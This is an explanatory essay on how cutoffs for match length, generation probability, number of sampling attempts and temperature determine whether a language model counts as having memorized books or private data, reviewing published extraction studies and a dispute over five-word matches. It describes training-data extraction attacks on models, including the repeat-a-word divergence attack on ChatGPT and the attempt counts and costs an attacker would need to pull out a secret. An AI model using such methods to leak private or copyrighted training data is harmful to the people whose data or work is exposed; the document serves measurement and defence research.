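# How cutoffs decide whether a language model counts as knowing or reproducing something

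## What a cutoff does to a measurement

A cutoff is the value at which a measurement turns into a yes or a no. People who evaluate large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use cutoffs to decide whether a model has memorized a book, knows a fact or has a capability. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tests Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B on the novel *The Da Vinci Code*, using three defensible rules for what counts as memorized. It reports that the model has memorized 12.3% of the book if it must output a passage word for word within 100,000 attempts, 18.7% if a few small differences are acceptable, and 68.5% if the passage only has to be more probable than the prose of a similar book the model never saw.

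### Tokens, prompts and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a starting text, called the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the usual test of memorization, the evaluator splits a passage into a prefix, which goes into the prompt, and a suffix, which the model should produce if it has memorized the passage.

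The chance that the model outputs one particular sequence is its generation probability. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each one computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(sequence | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

A passage's generation probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 90%, 80% and 50% have a generation probability of 36%. The product shrinks quickly with length. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 50 tokens at 90% each, which come to about 0.5%. A hundred such tokens come to about 0.0027%. For a 50-token suffix, a generation probability of 1% requires an average of about 91% per token, and ordinary prose is rarely that predictable.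 Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute the generation probability in one pass over the text, without running the model thousands of times.

The result also depends on how the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so one prompt gives one output. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so outputs vary between runs. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 60% at each of 50 steps. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, because the correct token is always the most probable, while sampling would reproduce it about eight times in a trillion attempts. Now suppose the correct token is certain at 49 steps and has a probability of 45% at the remaining one, where another token has 55%. Greedy decoding never reproduces the passage, while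 sampling does so in about 45% of attempts. An evaluator who runs only greedy decoding therefore applies an unstated cutoff, because a passage counts as reproduced only if the correct token is the most probable one at every step.

### Memorization, extraction, knowledge and capability

Memorization is a property of the model. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay written for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) say that a model has memorized a specific piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Both "near-exact" and "substantial" need a cutoff. They deliberately leave "near-exact" open because their legal argument works with any reasonable test that everyone applies consistently, but an evaluator has to pick a number.

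Extraction means prompting a model so that it outputs a memorized text, verbatim or nearly so. Successful extraction is evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt shows little, because a different prompt might have worked. An output can also match the training data without counting as extraction. Cooper and colleagues (2026) told a model to repeat passages in the prompt, and it repeated passages from its training data and passages that were not in that data at the same rate. The matches were perfect but gave no information about memorization, since the model was copying from the prompt.

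Unlike a memorized text, a fact has no fixed wording. A model that knows the capital of France should accept "Paris" and "the city of Paris", however the question is phrased. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note that research lacks a well-defined notion of knowledge for language models, and they propose one. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong answer and compute the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If a question has one correct answer and 100 wrong ones, and the correct answer outscores 95 of them, the degree of knowledge is 0.95. They reserve "perfect knowledge" for a degree of 1, so whoever uses the measure has to decide whether 0.95 also counts as knowing.

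A capability concerns a kind of task, such as solving equations or finding flaws in software, and many different outputs usually count as success. The probability of success is again a matter of degree. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in a single attempt, from capability, which requires only that the model can produce a correct answer. This definition needs a cutoff to be usable, and the paper sets it at a success probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead requires a success probability far enough above zero to rule out lucky guesses.

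The choice of cutoff can reverse a comparison. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. In one case, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but not all, and never solves the tenth. The first case scores 60% whether the cutoff is one success or four. The second scores 90% if one success is enough and 0% if all four attempts must succeed.

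### Operational definitions

An operational definition defines a word by the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman introduced the idea in 1927, writing that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman held that measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon with light are two operations and therefore, strictly, involve two concepts. Scientists may use one name for both as long as the procedures agree wherever both apply. The three rules for *The Da Vinci Code* give different results for the same book and model, so by Bridgman's standard "percentage memorized" refers to three different quantities.

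Most philosophers now think Bridgman went too far in equating a concept with the procedure for measuring it. If the two were the same, the procedure could never be wrong, and it would make no sense to ask whether a test is valid. People mean more by "length" than any one way of measuring it, and the same is true of "memorization". A rule that counts repeating the prompt as extraction is precise, but it is a bad rule because it conflicts with everything else people mean by memorization. So an evaluator needs an operational definition and reasons for it that come from outside the procedure.

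Social scientists have long dealt with this problem. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow from them a sequence of steps for evaluating AI systems: start from the broad concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, and only then measure. Keeping the steps separate lets people who cannot judge the instrument, such as policymakers or users, still argue about the definition. One of their examples is regurgitation, the output of training data whether or not the user intended it. Often nobody settles openly whether a match of 30 tokens is enough or 50 are needed, or whether a translation counts as near-verbatim. When an evaluation gives no definition, which *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) notes is often the case in practice, the cutoff becomes the definition by default.

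### Why there has to be a yes or a no

Generation probabilities run from 0 to 1 without a natural gap, but a company must either release a model or hold it back, and a court either finds infringement or does not. Wallach and colleagues list the decisions that evaluations serve as whether to use a system for some purpose, deploy it in some setting, or redesign it. To get from a measurement to a decision, a person or a rule has to set a cutoff.

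Lines also come in earlier than that, whenever someone counts. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues computed a generation probability for overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout a book. To turn thousands of probabilities into one figure they used coverage, the share of the book that lies inside passages counted as matches. That requires a yes or a no for every passage. Here are their results for Llama 3.1 70B and two novels:

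| Minimum generation probability | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 75.44% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 43.26% | 0.12% |

The model and its probabilities are the same in every row. Suppose we add a second cutoff and call a book memorized when coverage reaches half. *Harry Potter* then counts as memorized when the first cutoff is 1% or 10%, but not when it is 50%, while *Sandman Slim* doesn't count as memorized at any of these settings. An evaluator can learn that the choice of cutoff didn't matter for *Sandman Slim* only by trying several values. Reporting a result at many cutoff values is called a sweep, and it shows which conclusions depend on the choice.

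### Two kinds of error

Wherever the cutoff is set, some answers will be wrong. A false positive is a yes when the true answer is no, and a false negative is a no when the true answer is yes. Suppose a model has memorized 100 out of 10,000 passages, and a test catches 80 of them but gives a false positive for 1% of the other 9,900.

| | Memorized (100) | Not memorized (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Test result: yes | 80 correct | 99 false positives |
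| Test result: no | 20 false negatives | 9,801 correct |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-memorized passages that get a yes, here 1%. It is easily confused with the share of yes results that are wrong, here 99 out of 179, or 55%. When the target is rare, most yes results can be wrong even if the false-positive rate is low.

A stricter cutoff would reduce false positives but miss more of the memorized passages. If it cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% and caught only 50 of the 100 memorized passages, about 10 of the roughly 60 yes results would be wrong. No cutoff can eliminate both errors if the two groups' scores overlap, so the choice depends on how much harm each error would do.

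Researchers who study memorization have mostly preferred false negatives to false positives. Cooper and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if the model generates it with a probability of at least 0.1%. They chose this value cautiously and describe their results as a lower bound. This preference is reasonable for a scientist who wants a claim to survive scrutiny, but it would be strange for someone checking whether a model can help build a weapon, because a missed capability may do far more harm than a false alarm.

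### Three questions for one cutoff

People often ask a single cutoff to settle three separate questions:

- Is this evidence that the thing is there at all?
- Can someone bring it out in practice?
- Is it enough to matter?

Whether a match length, a minimum probability or a pass mark is a good choice depends on which of the three questions it is used to answer.

A model can contain information that it doesn't output. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers using the models' internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is far from what most people mean by knowing, but it is fair evidence that the information is present, even though a user who asks the model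 would not see it.

Failing to get a model to do something is also weaker evidence that it can't than it looks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* points out that after zero successes in 128 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success in a single attempt. At a rate of 2.3%, a model that failed all 128 attempts would still have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100.

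How much reproduced text is enough to matter depends on who is asking. A leaked credit card number is only a few tokens long but matters to its owner, while a model may reproduce a longer copyright notice, found in thousands of books, every time without harming anyone. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that proof of memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove copying in the legal sense. It notes that US law protects a news report that mainly conveys facts only against near-identical copying, while a novel can be protected even against substantial rewording. No single match length therefore fits both. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law, but they leave open whether that copy infringes. Haviv and colleagues reply that what counts is whether people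 can retrieve the work, and they compare the model to an encrypted file for which nobody has the key.

In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the early extraction studies, objects to using their results to answer questions about copyright. The studies looked for leaks of private data, so the researchers set strict rules that would give an irrefutable lower bound. In one study, they tried to extract 350,000 training images from an image generator, with 500 outputs for each, and found 109 near-copies. A court filing then cited 109 out of 175 million outputs as evidence that such models rarely reproduce expressive work. Carlini argues that the right denominator is 350,000, which makes the rate 500 times higher, and that even this rate is not evidence about copyright. A study designed for that purpose might have found a much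 higher rate, but nobody had run one.

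## Choosing how long a match must be

Any long output from a model shares some wording with any novel, because both contain common phrases such as "at the end of the". An evaluator therefore has to decide how long a match must be to count. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), a study of commercial chatbots, requires a match so long that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation, even though this rule will miss some memorized text. The required length depends on how predictable the text is and how much output the evaluator searches.

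### Why coincidence fades with length

A model that has never seen a passage can still guess parts of it from grammar, common phrases and the subject. To reproduce the whole passage by luck, it has to guess every token correctly. The table shows how often this would happen if the chance of a correct guess were the same for every token.

| Chance of a right guess per token | 7 tokens (about 5 words) | 32 tokens (about 24 words) | 50 tokens (about 37 words) |
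|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8% | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 124 billion |
| 90% | 48% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 87% | 52% | 36% |

If a model has a 60% chance of matching each token, it will sometimes match five words by accident but almost never 37. If the chance is 98%, it will match 50 tokens in a row in more than a third of attempts, so even a match that long is no evidence of memorization.

Some long sequences are so predictable that a model can produce them without having memorized them. These false positives were a serious problem in the first study of extraction from large language models, published by Carlini and colleagues in 2021. Cooper and colleagues (2026) recall two kinds: trivial sequences, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and repeated phrases, such as "I love you" over and over. They also found that Llama 3.1 70B continued the repeated nonsense "green pizza telescope green pizza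 telescope" with high probability. Such matches can run to hundreds of tokens, so no minimum length will exclude them. A minimum length can also exclude real memorization. A random 20-character password is far shorter than 50 tokens, but a model that outputs it was almost certainly trained on it. Length works well as a proxy for improbability mainly in ordinary prose.

The same study measured the effect of length with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ends. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly. At 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 1.84% on the later ones. About a quarter of the apparent extraction would therefore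 be expected without any memorization. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%, which rests on a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

The longer minimum also misses a lot of memorized text. Subtracting the false-positive rate leaves about 5.7% of the training passages at 10 tokens and 0.7% at 50. The 10-token test therefore suggests more memorized text overall, but it doesn't distinguish the memorized matches from the others. The 50-token test finds more if the evaluator also requires a minimum generation probability, set so that only 0.1% of the new passages pass. The excess over the false-positive rate is then 1.06% for 10-token passages and 2.64% for 50-token passages. The short passages do worse because so many new ones also get high probabilities, which raises the cutoff.

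### How 50 tokens became the convention

Carlini and colleagues set no minimum length in their 2021 definition. A string was extractable if some prompt made it the model's most probable continuation. To remove false positives, they kept an output only if the model gave it a much higher probability than a smaller model did, or than its compressed size would suggest.

Over the next two years, researchers moved to the simpler test with a prefix and a suffix. Cooper and colleagues trace this test to papers by Lee and colleagues (2022) and Carlini and colleagues (2023), and call it the standard metric in research and in the reports companies publish with new models. The usual suffix was 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

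In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used the same minimum in a different situation. They found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, would eventually stop and output other text, some of it from its training data. A test with a prefix compares the model's output only with the words that follow that prefix in the original passage. Here there was no prefix and so no expected answer, and the researchers had to search everything the model wrote for matches anywhere in a huge collection of web text. Such a broad search finds more coincidental matches, so they had to rely more on the minimum length to exclude them.

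The 50-token cutoff is a convention rather than a natural threshold. It began as a cautious choice and became common, and researchers kept it partly because it lets them compare results. The Wikipedia experiment later supported it, but only for one model and one kind of prose. Studies of Pythia, a family of research models with public training data, often use 32 tokens instead, or about 24 words. If each token has a 90% chance of matching, a 32-token match is nearly seven times as likely as a 50-token match, so percentages from the two kinds of study aren't comparable.

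Minimum lengths are also hard to compare when they are measured in different units. Mueller and colleagues (2024) took their minimum of 160 characters, roughly 27 English words, from German copyright law. Tokens also vary between models, because each model family splits text differently. They are usually shorter in code and in languages that are rare in the training data, so 50 tokens there cover less text than 50 tokens of English prose.

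Even a length given in words can be ambiguous. One research team counted words with a tool that separates punctuation and splits at apostrophes, so it divides "I don't know" into five units. An evaluator also has to decide whether a changed comma or capital letter ends a run. That decision matters most for long runs, which contain more places for such a change. Readers can avoid these conversions if a report gives the minimum in words or characters as well as tokens, and says how it treats punctuation.

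### The dispute over five-word matches

A much lower minimum match length produced one of the largest memorization figures of 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., first posted in March 2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrow set of examples, and here the task was to expand plot summaries into full prose.

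To prepare a test, they split a book into excerpts and had GPT-4o summarize each one in about half its length, naming the characters and keeping the order of the sentences. They then gave the fine-tuned model each summary, told it to write an excerpt of a given length in the author's style, and sampled 100 outputs. A program compared every output with the entire book and marked each run of at least five matching words. If part of a run also appeared in the prompt as a run of five or more words, the program removed that part. The final score was the share of the book that the remaining runs covered.

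The researchers tested 81 books. For 30, they fine-tuned the models on other books by the same author, and average coverage was 35.2%. For the other 51, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested books by 32 other authors. Average coverage was higher, at 48.5%, which suggests that the models weren't simply learning to imitate one writer. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4% over all 81 books, and its longest matching run was 26 words. The longest run from a fine-tuned model exceeded 460 words.

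#### What pooling does

The score pools matches from all the outputs, so a word counts as covered if any one of 100 attempts reproduces it as part of a run. If an unrelated output has a 1% chance of containing a particular five-word run from the book, the chance that at least one of 100 such outputs contains it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The test used about 300 excerpts per book, so each coverage figure draws on about 30,000 outputs, which together are about 100 times as long as the book.

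A longer minimum can offset this. If each additional word would match by chance one time in five, requiring three more words makes a coincidence 125 times less likely, which more than cancels the effect of searching 100 times as much text. The right minimum therefore depends on the amount of output, and one that works for a single output per passage may be too short for 100 outputs.

Because coverage pools matches from all outputs, a single output that contains half a book can produce the same percentage as 30,000 outputs that each contain a few of the book's phrases. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output contained a run of more than 20 words from its own excerpt.

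#### The objections

Cooper and colleagues first object that the five-word minimum is too short. Five words are about seven tokens, which is shorter than the 10-token matches that produced so many false positives on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia test made a correct guess easier by giving the model the preceding 50 tokens of the true text. But it allowed only one attempt and one place to match, while Liu and colleagues allowed 100 attempts and a match anywhere in a whole book.

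Another objection is that the prompts may leak the wording. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Anna left the red suitcase on the platform at Dover", and the summary reads "Anna forgets her red suitcase on the station platform in Dover". A model that has never seen the novel could easily write "left the red suitcase on the platform". The program wouldn't remove any of this seven-word match, because the longest run it shares with the summary is only four words. Names and unusual objects make such a match look like strong evidence of memorization, even though the summary supplied them.

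Cooper and colleagues had seen something similar with another method, in which a program searches for a prompt that makes a model output a chosen quotation. They got Llama 2 13B to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The program's prompts often contained words from the quotation. This shows that leakage can produce a false positive, but it doesn't show how often that happens with plot summaries.

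Their remaining objection is that Liu and colleagues didn't run the test on text the models couldn't have memorized. For books, the obvious choice is novels published after the models' training ended. The procedure would stay the same, including the fine-tuning, the summaries, the 100 outputs and the five-word minimum. Any coverage it found would be the combined false-positive level from coincidence, pooling and leakage.

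#### What remains at longer minimums

A revised version of the paper breaks the coverage down by the length of the runs. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the covered words lie in runs of 5 to 9 words, 11.7% in runs of 10 to 19, 6.1% in runs of 20 to 49, and 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying these shares by the average coverage of 48.5% gives a rough idea of what would remain at a stricter minimum:

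| Minimum run | Share of covered words that remains | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 100% | 48.5% |
| 10 words | 23.4% | 11.4% |
| 20 words | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| 50 words | 5.6% | 2.7% |

The usual minimum of 50 tokens, or 37 words, would fall between the last two rows. Depending on the minimum, the models count as able to reproduce about half of the text in these books or about a twentieth. Most of the drop occurs between five words and ten.

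Individual books differ widely from the average. Runs of 50 words or more cover 68.9% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman. Neither coincidence nor a leaky summary can explain that, since nobody could reconstruct even 50 consecutive words of a novel from a description of the plot, let alone most of the book. Choosing a cutoff of five words or 50 makes little difference to the conclusion for *Coraline*, but it decides the conclusion for a typical book in the study.

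A 50-word minimum isn't necessarily fairer, because short runs can be pieces of a longer memorized passage. Suppose a model reproduces 200 words of a novel but changes every tenth word. The output then contains 20 runs of nine words each. With a five-word minimum, 90% of the passage counts as covered, and with a ten-word minimum none of it does, although any reader would recognize it. Some of the 76.6% may come from passages like this. Once a program has reduced the output to a list of short runs, broken-up passages look the same as scattered coincidences. *Extracting books from production language models* deals with this by allowing small differences inside a match while still requiring the whole match to be long.

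#### What the controls test

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues defend the five-word measure with two checks. One estimates how much coverage arises by chance. They paired each of the 30 books from the same-author tests with three unrelated books and found that the text of the unrelated book covered 0.9% of the first book on average. When they replaced the unrelated book's text with the 100 outputs the models had generated for each of its excerpts, the average rose to 11.1%. They note that both figures are far below the results for fine-tuned models on the right books, and conclude that the scores reflect genuine memorization.

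The rise from 0.9% to 11.1% directly measures the effect of pooling, since the main change is that the program searches 100 times as much text. The 11.1% floor is nearly a third of the 35.2% average in the same-author tests. It is also higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, even though GPT-4o had received summaries of the right books. Fine-tuning probably makes a model's prose more like published fiction in general, which would raise the number of chance matches with any novel.

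In the tests across authors, runs of 5 to 9 words cover about 37% of the average book (76.6% of 48.5%). If the floor is about the same there and consists almost entirely of short runs, coincidence accounts for 11 of those 37 percentage points. The other 26 could come from fragments of memorized passages, leaked wording, or both.

This check can't separate the two, because the outputs came from summaries of a different book. Those prompts contained none of the names, objects or events of the book under test, so the check measures coincidence and pooling but not leakage, which was one of the things in dispute.

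The other check addresses leakage. For each of 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the researchers took the longest run that any of the 100 outputs shared with the book. They then tested whether this run was longer when the summary overlapped more with the excerpt. They measured the overlap in four ways, including the shares of the excerpt's names and content words that appeared in the summary. All four correlations were close to zero, between −0.02 and +0.08.

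That is good evidence that the summaries were not responsible for the long runs, because more detailed summaries should then have produced longer ones. But the check uses only the longest match in each excerpt, while three quarters of the covered words are in runs of fewer than ten words. An excerpt with one 12-word match gets the same score as an excerpt that also has thirty 6-word matches, although their coverage is very different.

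A correlation also can't detect a leak that affects all excerpts about equally, because it measures only whether differences between summaries go with differences in matching. On average, the summaries contained 57% of the excerpt's names and 20% of its other content words. If that is already enough to produce many short matches, a summary containing slightly more of the excerpt's words may add few more. The correlation would then stay near zero even though leakage had raised every book's coverage.

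#### Other evidence for memorization

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels led to about as much extraction as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories led to much less. In their conference abstract, Liu and colleagues call the latter "near-zero extraction" and infer that the task of expanding summaries doesn't produce the matches by itself. GPT-4o's outputs did contain almost no long runs, but its coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% before fine-tuning to 19.4% after fine-tuning on the machine-written stories. If 19.4% is close to zero, a similar score for another book isn't evidence that the model has memorized a fifth of it.

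This experiment also changes the fine-tuning data while keeping the tested book the same. Fine-tuning on good literary prose might make a model more likely to reproduce text it memorized from other books, as the researchers believe, or it might make the model better at turning a detailed summary into the kind of sentence a novelist would write. Either effect would raise the coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*, and telling them apart would require testing a book the model has never seen.

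The three models also agree closely on which books have high coverage, with correlations of at least 0.90. The researchers attribute this to shared training data, but it could also come from the summaries, because all three models received the same ones and any that contained a book's wording could raise coverage for all of them. The link between coverage and popularity is stronger evidence of memorization. Books with more ratings on the website Goodreads had higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Memorization would explain this because popular books appear more often in training data, and there is no obvious reason why summaries of popular books would leak more wording. Popular fiction may use more common phrases, but that effect would have to be strong to produce a correlation of this size.

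The long runs show that these models have memorized substantial parts of some books. Given the popularity pattern, a good part of the short-run coverage is probably memorization too. That share is unknown, so the 48.5% average can't be used to estimate how much of a book the models have memorized.

A test on new books could supply the missing number and even justify a five-word minimum. Suppose novels from after the training period averaged 15% under the full procedure, against 48.5% for the older ones. That 33.5-point difference would be good evidence that the models had memorized parts of the older books, although no single five-word match would prove that a model had memorized the passage containing it. If the new novels averaged 40%, the procedure itself would account for most of the reported coverage. The evaluator would first have to remove any older text that the new novels quote,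 since a model may well have memorized it.

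## Choosing how probable the output must be, and how many attempts to allow

A model may produce a 50-token match once in six attempts or once in a million, so an evaluator who has set a minimum match length also has to decide how probable the match must be and how many attempts to allow. Researchers used to make both decisions implicitly, because most tested with greedy decoding, which gives one output per prompt.

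### What greedy decoding misses

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a passage that greedy decoding fails to reproduce. They gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its output with the next 50. The correct token was the most probable at each of the first 36 steps. At the 37th it came second, so greedy decoding picked a different token and the output diverged from the passage. Had the correct token been chosen there, the correct token would also have been the most probable at each of the 13 remaining steps. With sampling, the model reproduces all 50 tokens in 16.2% of attempts.

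The greedy output as a whole was less probable than the passage it missed, because greedy decoding picks each token without regard to what follows. Beam search also gives a single output, but it looks further ahead by keeping several candidate continuations at each step and outputting the most probable one at the end. Cooper and colleagues used it with eight candidates to get Llama 3.1 70B to write out a near-exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D".

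Hayes and colleagues also compared greedy decoding with sampling on 10,000 passages from the energy company Enron's emails, which are in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract up to 9.04% given enough attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

The two higher figures depend on a sampling setting. At each step, the researchers sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens, a common method called top-k sampling, so a passage could not be produced if any of its tokens ranked lower. The 9.04% is the share of passages whose tokens all ranked in the top 40. Without this limit, every passage would have at least a tiny probability, and enough attempts would extract all of them, whether or not the model had memorized them.

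Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more of the emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data. Sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

### From one attempt to many

Let *q* be the chance that one attempt reproduces the passage. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Hayes and colleagues therefore count a passage as extractable with *n* attempts and probability *p* if

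1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* ≥ *p*

For the passage that greedy decoding missed, *q* is 0.162. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.838^6, or about 65%, after 6 attempts, and 95% after 17. Solving for *n* gives the number of attempts needed:

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

A 99% chance of at least one success would take 27 attempts. On average, the first success takes 1/*q* attempts, where *q* is the chance of success on each attempt. Here that is about six, but about a third of the people who try six times will not succeed.

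To check the formula, the researchers generated 1,000 outputs for each of 250 passages. The passages appeared about as often as the formula predicts when *q* comes from the model's own probabilities.

Together, the numbers *n* and *p* set a single cutoff for *q*. The table shows how probable a passage must be in one attempt to count as extractable.

| Attempts allowed | 10% chance of success | 50% chance | 95% chance |
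|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.69% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.069% | 0.30% |

Different combinations of *p* and the number of attempts can give the same cutoff for *q*. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling matched the greedy rate at about 17 attempts when *p* was 50%, and at about 169 attempts when *p* was 99.9%. Both combinations give a cutoff of about 4%. If the cutoff is higher than that, greedy decoding finds more passages than sampling does. The greedy rate therefore overstates what users will see if they sample only a few times, and understates what an attacker can get with many attempts.

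### How many attempts to allow

Hayes and colleagues recommend no values for *n* and *p* because the right values depend on the text. A company might release a model that readily reproduces generic phrases but hold back one that has even a small chance of leaking someone's personal data. They suggest starting from the number of attempts an attacker could make. If an attacker could make 10,000, the developer should make sure that extracting the sensitive text would take more than that. A developer who controls access to the model can also limit the number of attempts.

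If a million output tokens cost $1, a thousand attempts at a 50-token passage would cost five cents and a million attempts would cost $50, ignoring the cost of the prompts. Someone who wants one particular secret can therefore afford a number of attempts that would look high for ordinary use. Extracting a whole book this way costs much more, since the attacker has to repeat the attempts for thousands of passages.

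The attacker also has to recognize the right output. Someone looking for a credit card number can try each candidate, so one success in 1,000 attempts may be as useful as success on the first, but someone who wants the next paragraph of a novel can't tell which of 1,000 plausible paragraphs is real. Allowing many attempts therefore makes more sense for text that the attacker can verify.

A limit based on one attacker's attempts also leaves out accidental reproduction. If a million users each enter a prompt once, and the prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing a memorized passage, about 1,000 of them will receive it.

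The chance per attempt also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values shift probability toward the top choice, and near zero the result is greedy decoding. Suppose that at each of 50 steps the correct token has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has 10%. At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the passage in 0.5% of attempts. At 0.5, the correct token's probability rises to 98.8%, and the model reproduces the passage in 54% of attempts. But if the correct token at one step is the one with 10%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts its probability at that step to 1.2%.

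Many companies let users choose the temperature, so an evaluator who tests only one temperature may underestimate what an attacker could extract with the same number of attempts.

### Why a probability cutoff depends on length

A cutoff for a whole passage is stricter for long passages than for short ones, because the generation probability is a product with one factor per token. If the passage has *L* tokens, a cutoff of *q* requires an average of *q*^(1/*L*) per token. (This is the geometric mean, the value that would give the same product if every token had it.)

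| Minimum for the whole passage | 10 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

At a cutoff of 0.1%, the average probability per token has to be about 0.87 over 50 tokens but only 0.50 over 10. A model can often reach 0.50 on a short phrase through grammar and common expressions alone. Shortening the passages while keeping the 0.1% cutoff therefore loosens the test in two ways, because the model has fewer tokens to reproduce and needs a lower average probability on them.

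A long passage can fail a probability cutoff even when each shorter piece of it passes. Given 25 tokens from *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B has a 36.1% chance of producing the next 275 exactly. The passage fails a 50% cutoff, although the average probability per token is above 99.6%. If the probability is spread evenly across the tokens, each 50-token piece has about an 83% chance and passes.

Tests of different lengths aren't equivalent even when they use the same average probability per token. An average of 0.87 corresponds to a cutoff for the whole sequence of about 25% for 10 tokens, 0.1% for 50 and one in a million for 100. A sequence of 10 tokens at that average may be a stock phrase, but 100 tokens are much harder to explain without memorization.

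The risk of a leak depends on the probability of the whole passage, since a thief needs every digit of a card number. To treat a passage's probability as evidence of memorization, an evaluator needs to know how probable passages of the same length are when the model has never seen them, so Cooper and colleagues later derived cutoffs from control texts.

### Two hundred books at one cutoff

In the latest version of their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. They started a new 100-token window every 10 characters, used the first half of each window as the prompt and applied their 0.1% cutoff to the second half.

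An earlier version of the paper, which tested 17 models on 50 books, used a minimum probability of 0.01%. In the later version, the researchers support the higher minimum with experiments on text that the models could not have memorized, where distinctive passages had probabilities far below 0.1%. They think a lower cutoff would also have been safe.

A suffix with a 0.1% chance of being generated takes 1,000 attempts on average to appear. It has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. This is an impractical way to copy a book, since the user would already need about half of its text to write the prompts. The 0.1% cutoff is therefore better for showing that a text is in the model than that a user could practically extract it.

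Coverage varied enormously between books and models. These are some of the results for three models whose training data included all of the books:

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 81.2% | 67.3% | 1.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 68.7% | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
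| *Beloved* | 12.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

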